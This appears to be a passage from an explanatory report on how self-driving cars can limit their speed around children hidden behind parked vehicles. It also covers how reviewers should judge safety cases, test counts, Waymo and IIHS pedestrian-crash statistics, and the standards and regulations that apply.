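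As the car moves, the software rules out areas that it can now see are empty. It also uses earlier observations. Suppose the car saw six metres of empty pavement leading up to the front of a van, and then the van hid that stretch. After one second, a child running at 3 m/s could have covered only three of those metres and would need at least another second to come out in front of the van. At 17 mph, the car travels 7.6 metres in that second and may already be past.

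The method can guarantee that the car won't drive into anyone who moves no faster than the assumed speed. The guarantee holds even if a child is very unlikely to be there, because the method doesn't use probabilities. But the guarantee relies on the sensors to tell empty road from road they can't see, so it fails if a lidar reports a clear space where there is a small child. The drawback of the method is that the software treats a van outside a nursery as equally dangerous at 8:30 a.m. and 3 a.m., unless an engineer gives it different assumptions.

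### Planning under uncertainty

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical description of a choice made without knowing the full situation. Here, the unknown is whether a child is behind the van. The planner starts with a probability that a child is there, updates it with each new observation, and estimates how each action would turn out with and without a child. It then weights the delay, discomfort and harm from each action by their probabilities, adds them up, and picks the action with the lowest total.

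Suppose slowing down for the van adds three seconds to the trip, and the car will hit a child who runs out unless it has slowed down. In the earlier example with the ball, the chance of a child was about 1 in 25,000 without a ball and 9% with one. If the engineers count a collision as equal to 50,000 seconds of delay, or about 14 hours, the expected harm from not slowing down equals 2 seconds of delay without a ball and 4,500 seconds with one, so the car slows down only when it detects the ball. If they count a collision as 100,000 seconds, the expected harm without a ball rises to 4 seconds, and the car slows down for every such van.

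A planner like this can also find useful actions that a fixed rule omits, such as moving sideways early to see past the van. But it can't guarantee any single child's safety. At best, it keeps the average penalty low, and only if the probabilities and penalties it uses are right. Checking every possible future would take too long, so a real planner samples some of them and may miss a rare but important one. The tester should ask what penalty the company assigns to a collision, since that number can determine whether the car slows down at all.

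### A checker that can override the planner

A learned planner may choose good speeds most of the time without anyone being able to prove it. Engineers can add a much simpler program that checks each proposed path before the car follows it. When the car passes a parked van, the checker measures the side gap, calculates the speed limit from the formula and rejects any plan that exceeds it. It then lowers the speed or switches to a prepared stop. Waymo already has a separate onboard layer that checks trajectories, but it is unclear from the company's description whether this layer limits speed near hidden areas.

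The checker has to act while a safe option still exists. If it runs ten times a second, it must confirm that the car could still stop after following the proposed plan for another tenth of a second. Applying the limit well before the van is even better, because slowing from 25 to 17 mph at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 17 metres. If the checker applies the limit only when the car is level with the van, the car has to brake hard.

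A short program like this is easy to test, but it can guarantee only its own calculations. If its input is a list of detected objects, it will ignore any pedestrian the detector missed. It should therefore get a map of the areas the sensors have confirmed to be empty, and treat everywhere else as possibly occupied. The system also needs a clear rule for which command to follow when commands conflict. Uber's test car in Tempe lacked such a rule.

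| Method | What it guarantees | What can break the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | The car doesn't cause a crash if others act within set limits | A child who runs faster than the assumed limit |
| Reachable sets | The planned path avoids every position a hidden person could reach | The same, or a sensor that reports occupied space as empty |
| POMDP | No guarantee for a single encounter, only a low average cost | – |
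| Override checker | The car follows no plan that fails the check | A wrong input, or a hazard that the check leaves out |

A car could combine these methods, using a POMDP to choose its speed on an ordinary street and a checker based on reachable sets to stop it from going too fast past a van.

### What caution costs

The most obvious drawback is the delay. A car takes 18 seconds to pass a 200-metre row of parked vehicles at 25 mph, but 71 seconds at the 6 mph limit for a 1.5-metre gap. On a long residential street, few passengers would accept this, and drivers stuck behind the car might overtake it dangerously.

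Sudden braking also risks a rear-end collision. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 25 mph mistakes a shadow for a child and brakes at 7 m/s². The driver behind is following one second back at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes equally hard. That driver needs 5.6 metres more than the gap between them and hits the robotaxi. If the robotaxi brakes at 2 m/s² instead, the driver behind, still braking at 7 m/s², can stop with about 17 metres to spare. This favours choosing a low speed in advance, because a car that is already going slowly rarely has to brake hard and can respond gently to a doubtful detection.

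Strict rules can also stop a car from moving at all. With a 0.3-second reaction and a child running at 3 m/s, the formula does not allow the car to move if the side gap is less than 0.9 metres, which is common in narrow streets. Stopped cars are dangerous if they block an ambulance. In an incident unrelated to hidden pedestrians, many Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut on 22 December 2025, and the company temporarily suspended its service, according to KQED.

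One way round this is to accept a small risk of a slow collision. If u is the highest impact speed that the engineers will allow, the limit becomes:

v = a(T − t) + √(a²(T − t)² + u²)

With u at 6 mph, the limit for a 1.5-metre gap rises from 6 to about 10 mph, and a car with 0.8 metres of space can pass at about 5 mph. But the engineers can then no longer promise that the car will never hit the child. They need good evidence about injuries to small children at 6 mph, including injuries from falls, because the minor injuries in Santa Monica are only one case.

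### Setting a limit by place and time

Imitating human drivers is an unreliable way for a driving model to learn caution around people it can't see yet. If a child runs out on only one pass in 20,000, almost every recording of a driver passing the spot at 25 mph ends without a collision. A model trained to copy those drivers learns that 25 mph is normal there. Adding simulated run-outs to the training would help, but a tester still couldn't be sure that the model would slow down for a hiding place that wasn't in its training.

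An explicit limit is easier to check and to explain to a regulator, but it can start or end in the wrong place. In Santa Monica, the legal limit rose from 15 to 25 mph about 12 metres before the crash, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The queue of cars, with at least one child getting out, extended beyond the point where the limit rose. The car's own limit should have stayed low until the car had passed the last queued vehicle, regardless of the legal limit.

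Whether a lower speed limit is justified also depends on the time of day. Driving 100 metres at 15 mph instead of 25 mph adds six seconds. Suppose a child runs out on one pass in 10,000 during drop-off, and on one in a million late at night. For each child who runs out in front of a car travelling at the lower speed, the fleet is delayed by about 17 hours in total during drop-off and almost 1,700 hours at night. The delay during drop-off is easy to justify, but the delay at night might not be, especially if the same delay would prevent more injuries on another street.

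Engineers can set a default speed limit for each stretch of road and hour of the day, starting with the side gap, the usual road surface and the places where parked vehicles block the view. They can then adjust it using school calendars, drop-off times and the fleet's own counts of children near the road. If the fleet also counts children outside the official school zone, the school-zone limit should extend there too. Counts from quiet streets will be small, so one week without children shouldn't be enough to raise a limit.

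A company can also keep its fleet off some streets at certain hours. Blad reported that Atlanta's school district, like Austin's, has asked Waymo not to offer rides during school pick-up and drop-off times. A company could meet part of such a request by routing its cars around school streets and moving passenger pick-up points a few blocks away, though this would not protect children elsewhere.

Learned context is most useful as an addition to these defaults. If the car detects a ball, an opening door or a queue outside a building that no map lists as a school, it should slow down further. It shouldn't raise the limit because the pavement looks empty, since the limit exists to protect people the car can't yet detect. The formula's limit for the measured side gap should also apply, so that a car passing close to a van in an unmapped street slows down even if nothing else suggests that a child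 is near.

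## Judging whether the evidence is good enough

Before a car with these speed limits carries passengers past a school, someone has to decide whether to believe it is safe there. That person may work for a regulator, an insurer or the company itself, and will mostly see documents and test results. The same result can be good evidence for one claim and nearly worthless for another, so the reviewer has to first establish exactly what the company is claiming.

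### Claims, arguments and doubts

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For example, the claim might be that a car stops for children who run into the road, and the evidence might be 500 successful stops for a dummy on a test track. The argument then has to explain why results with a dummy on an empty track should hold for children on a busy street.

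In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) use "defeater" to mean anything that would weaken or invalidate a claim. In one of their examples, the operator of a small drone claims it can fly safely in the current wind, and unexpected turbulence higher up would defeat that claim. They recommend recording who raised each doubt, which software version and conditions it applies to, how the engineers answered it, what risk remains, and what would reopen the question. They also recommend keeping the arguments the engineers rejected, because later reviewers can learn from them.

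Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a software release is ready, and uses its published crash statistics only to check this process afterwards. So even the company with the best-documented record doesn't offer that record as proof that its next release will be safe enough. Reviewers can find a complete published example in the safety case that Borg and colleagues wrote for SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking component that uses machine learning. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites this safety case.

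### A short safety case for children near schools

Nobody can test the claim that a car never strikes a child near a school, because no number of successful tests rules out a later failure. A testable version might be that, within 300 metres of a school at drop-off and pick-up times, the current software strikes fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the children who run out from behind a vehicle at up to 3 m/s. Five things have to be true for this claim to hold:

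| Step in the argument | Test that supports it | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car applies its school limit in the right places and at the right times | Drives past every school on the map at drop-off | The queue of parents' cars extends beyond the mapped zone |
| It passes hiding places slowly enough | Calculated limits, compared with logged speeds and side gaps | The car measures the side gap wrongly |
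| It reports the child to the planner in time | Track tests with child dummies of several heights, in several postures and kinds of light | The dummies are easier to detect than real children |
| It brakes as hard as the calculation assumes | Braking tests on dry and wet roads | Worn tyres or ice |
| No other feature cancels the braking | Simulated combinations of features and remote commands | An update adds a feature that nobody tested with the others |

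The tester also needs to test the whole car, on a track and in simulation, because parts that pass separately may still fail together.

Reviewers should be especially suspicious of the words "at up to 3 m/s", because a company can make a claim easier to prove by narrowing it. Suppose a reviewer finds that some children run at 4 m/s. With a side gap of 2.5 metres, the parked-van formula then gives a limit of 10 mph instead of 17 mph. The company can lower its limit, or it can show that such fast run-outs are very rare near schools and record the remaining risk. If it does neither, the reviewer should reject the claim.

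### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the car fails in a share p of encounters. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that the trials leave plausible:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a car completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials, and one that allows two needs about 63,000. The tester has to fix the number of trials beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good weakens the guarantee.

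Testing the five steps separately takes even more trials. If a failure at any step can cause a collision and each step gets an equal share of the allowance, each may fail only once in 50,000 encounters. Showing this takes 150,000 trials per step. Engineers can avoid some of this testing by building in a safety margin. For example, if the car passes the van more slowly than the formula requires, a slightly late detection no longer causes a collision.

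At five minutes each, 30,000 run-outs on a track would take more than 300 eight-hour days, so most trials have to be simulated. The simulation must include the part that might fail. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated about four crashes per 1,000 miles, some 2,000 times the human rate, from about 6,000 simulated episodes with Autoware's planner. Because the planner had perfect information about its surroundings, this is useful evidence about the planner but not about whether a detector finds children.

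### When 30,000 runs count as 100

The formula assumes that each trial is independent of the others. Suppose a tester builds 100 street scenes and runs each of them 300 times with slightly different timing. If the detector can't find a child in a dark coat against a particular hedge, it will probably fail in nearly all 300 runs of that scene, and if it can, it will probably pass them all. Survey statisticians use an approximate correction for such clusters:

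effective number of trials ≈ N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here N is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scene, and r measures how similar the results within a scene are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With no failures in 30,000 runs, the bounds are:

| r | Effective trials | Failure rate that the runs rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | About 7,500 | Above 1 in 2,500 |
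| 0.1 | About 970 | Above 1 in 320 |
| 1 | 100 | Above 1 in 33 |

If the car never fails, the tester can't estimate r from the failures, so a cautious reviewer counts scenes instead of runs. The scenes also have to be a fair sample of real encounters, because a thousand scenes with tall children in daylight don't support a claim about small children at dusk.

A bound from random testing doesn't cover attackers, because they don't choose inputs at random. Suppose one sticker pattern in a million makes the car miss a stop sign. A tester who tries 30,000 random patterns has a 97% chance of finding nothing, and the resulting bound is correct for random patterns. But an attacker who searches for the harmful pattern and finds it can print it and use it at every junction, and the car may then miss the sign every time. Evidence that the system withstands attackers has to be either a certificate of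 robustness or a record of how hard skilled people tried to break it, including with adaptive attacks.

### What the robotaxi record shows about pedestrians

The two most useful recent studies both cover Waymo, mainly because other robotaxi companies publish little or nothing about their mileage. Waymo did one itself, and the other is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded IIHS.

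| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Compared with | Human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, weighted towards where Waymo drives | Human drivers in the same urban areas, without freeways |
| Crashes counted | Those that injured a pedestrian | Those with a pedestrian that a reasonable person would report to police |
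| Waymo's crashes | 7, with 93 expected | 1, with about 4 expected |
| Difference | 93% fewer | 76% fewer |
| 95% interval | About 84% to 97% fewer | From 97% fewer to 69% more |

The interval for Waymo's figure comes from a simple calculation that treats the 93 expected crashes as exact. That number is uncertain, partly because Waymo raised the figure for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to police. Without this adjustment, the expected number would be about 63 and the reduction would still be 89%, so the adjustment doesn't explain the result.

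The IIHS study is more independent, but it doesn't establish whether Waymo's cars hit pedestrians less often than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer crashes per mile overall, with an interval of 60% to 75%. They had only one pedestrian crash, so the pedestrian crash rate could still be higher than that of human drivers. The pedestrian count also depends heavily on judgement. Across all companies, including drives with a human supervisor, they decided that 33 of 39 recorded contacts with pedestrians were too minor for a reasonable person to report. They also had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures and the companies' own crash descriptions.

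*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate, so it doesn't need mileage data. About half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty, with nobody on board to injure. According to Jang, this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Empty cars should have little effect on the pedestrian figures, because the injured person is outside the car.

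Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car is older and has less safety technology than Waymo's cars. A study of insurance claims that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo partly addresses this objection. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found that injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for those in recent cars.

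Together, these results are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do on surface streets in the same cities. They don't carry over to other companies. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to show a difference in deaths. And as Teoh and colleagues point out, having fewer crashes than the average human driver doesn't make a car "safe", since that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

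### What a good average leaves open

None of these studies separates children from adults or school streets from other streets. Suppose that 0.2% of Waymo's miles, or about 540,000, were near schools at drop-off and pick-up times. At the benchmark rate of 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.2 crashes there. At ten times the human crash rate, Waymo's cars would have had about two, which could easily be among the seven they had in total. Waymo's cars could therefore have 93% fewer of these crashes overall and still do much worse than human drivers near schools.

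Track tests and logged near misses will provide evidence much sooner than crash counts. To show with 95% confidence that it injures pedestrians at a lower rate than the benchmark, a fleet must drive almost nine million miles without injuring one. If only 0.2% of its miles are near schools at drop-off, it must drive about 4.4 billion miles in total. The human rate in those conditions may be higher than average, which would lower that total, but crash counts would still take much longer.

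The average also pools many software releases. The fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall came with a single release in August 2025, and the millions of miles driven before it did not reveal the fault. Koopman argues in Infobae that safety dashboards built on totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. The totals are even weaker evidence of robustness to attacks, because nobody is known to have used adversarial patches on Waymo's cars during those miles.

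### What the standards and rules require

A self-driving car can fail to detect a child even when its camera works and its software runs as written. Engineers call this a failure without a fault, and ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses it. Engineers who follow the standard look for conditions in which a working system is inadequate, such as low sun, then reduce the risk and test to find conditions they hadn't thought of. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for the parts that use machine learning, including their training data. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole self-driving vehicle. All three are voluntary, although a customer's contract can require them and a court may treat them as evidence of good practice.

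The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers need a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, a safety case, and monitoring after launch, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The forum's session report, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, says the drafts rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This suits a system that meets endlessly varied situations, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA called the rules a beginning rather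 than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

The forum adopted two versions. One is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in the EU and Japan, and it binds manufacturers in the countries that apply it. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, they don't have to follow it until NHTSA issues a matching rule. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026 as the date of entry into force. The approval version seems more likely to enter into force in early 2027, because countries normally have six months to object.

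American companies are already legally required to report certain crashes to NHTSA and recall cars with safety defects. The agency can investigate again if a remedy looks inadequate, as it did when it queried Waymo's school-bus fix. A federal standard, FMVSS 127, would require automatic braking for pedestrians on new light vehicles. IIHS's president said in Carrier Management (2024) that the standard covers both daylight and darkness. As issued in May 2024, it includes a daylight test in which a child-sized dummy comes out from behind parked cars.

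NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) set a compliance date of 1 September 2029, or a year later for small manufacturers. But a reviewer shouldn't count on the standard yet. In April 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by Harris, Cheatum and Brown, reported that litigation and a government freeze had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form it would take effect.

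### Who is responsible for a sticker

Hostile inputs don't fit neatly into either safety or cybersecurity. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. If mud covers part of a stop sign and the detector misses it, the safety engineers have to deal with the failure. But if someone puts a patterned sticker on the same part of the sign, the safety engineers can argue that it's the security team's job. The security team may be busy protecting the car's computers and networks, which an attacker doesn't need to break into to use a sticker.

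UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers in the countries that apply it to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. The matching engineering standard, ISO/SAE 21434, is voluntary, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is not binding. A careful carmaker could treat printed patches and lidar spoofing as threats under these documents, but testers can't work out from a general duty to manage risk which patterns to try or how hard to search. The safety case should therefore name one team responsible for hostile changes to the scene and include that team's results alongside those for fog and glare. If the safety case mentions neither patches nor spoofing, the reviewer should assume that nobody tested them.

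### Checking that a fix works

Suppose a car reacted late to a child crouching beside a van, and the company says an update has fixed the problem. The tester should first rebuild the scene and run the old software. If the old version passes, the test has missed the cause of the failure, and a pass by the new version is not evidence that the update worked.

Once the old version fails and the new one passes, the tester changes the details: the child's height and clothes, the colour of the van, the side gap, the light and the speed. The tester should keep some of these variations secret from the engineers who wrote the fix, who may otherwise tune the software to the test. The tester also reruns all the older tests, because a car that now detects crouching children might also brake for more bins. If the fix is a defence against attacks, the attacker in the test has to know about the defence.

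The company can then release the update to part of the fleet and count how often the cars encounter the situation and how often they fail in it. Near misses and late detections are useful to count because they are much more common than collisions.

Before the release, the company should write down which result would count as failure. Otherwise, it can explain away each bad result as it comes. In an invented example, the old software illegally passed one stopped school bus in every 200 encounters, and the company claims that an update cuts the rate to one in 2,000. It agrees to withdraw the update if the cars commit three or more violations in the first 1,000 encounters. Under this rule, the chance of withdrawing the update is 1.4% if the claim is true and 88% if the update changed nothing. Fewer than three violations wouldn't prove the claim, which would take about 6,000 encounters without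 a single violation.

### Evidence that looks stronger than it is

Two entries in this checklist come from Jang's work on federal crash reports. Companies often tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, so only the robotaxi was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Companies also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but a language model's classifications based only on the descriptions matched those records in only seven.

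| Evidence | Why it may be weak | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of simulated miles | The simulator may give the planner perfect information | Simulated sensor data, checked against track tests |
| Thousands of runs without a failure | They may repeat a few scenes | The number of different scenes and how the tester chose them |
| Fewer crashes than human drivers | The average can hide school streets and faulty releases | Results by place, time and software version |
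| A high detection score | It may leave out small or half-hidden people | Time to first detection, by height and distance |
| A failed attack | The search may have been poor | An attack designed around the defence |
| A quicker reaction than an attentive human's | Both may have started at too high a speed | A comparison in which each chooses its own speed |
| A count of towed vehicles | Robotaxis need towing for other reasons | Injuries, airbags and the other vehicle's damage |
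| The company's description of a crash | It may leave out facts or favour the company | Video, speed logs and contact data |
| A statement that the car meets a standard | The standard may set no pass mark | The safety case and the doubts still open |
| No citations since the fix | The cars may have met few buses, or nobody was recording | Violations per encounter |
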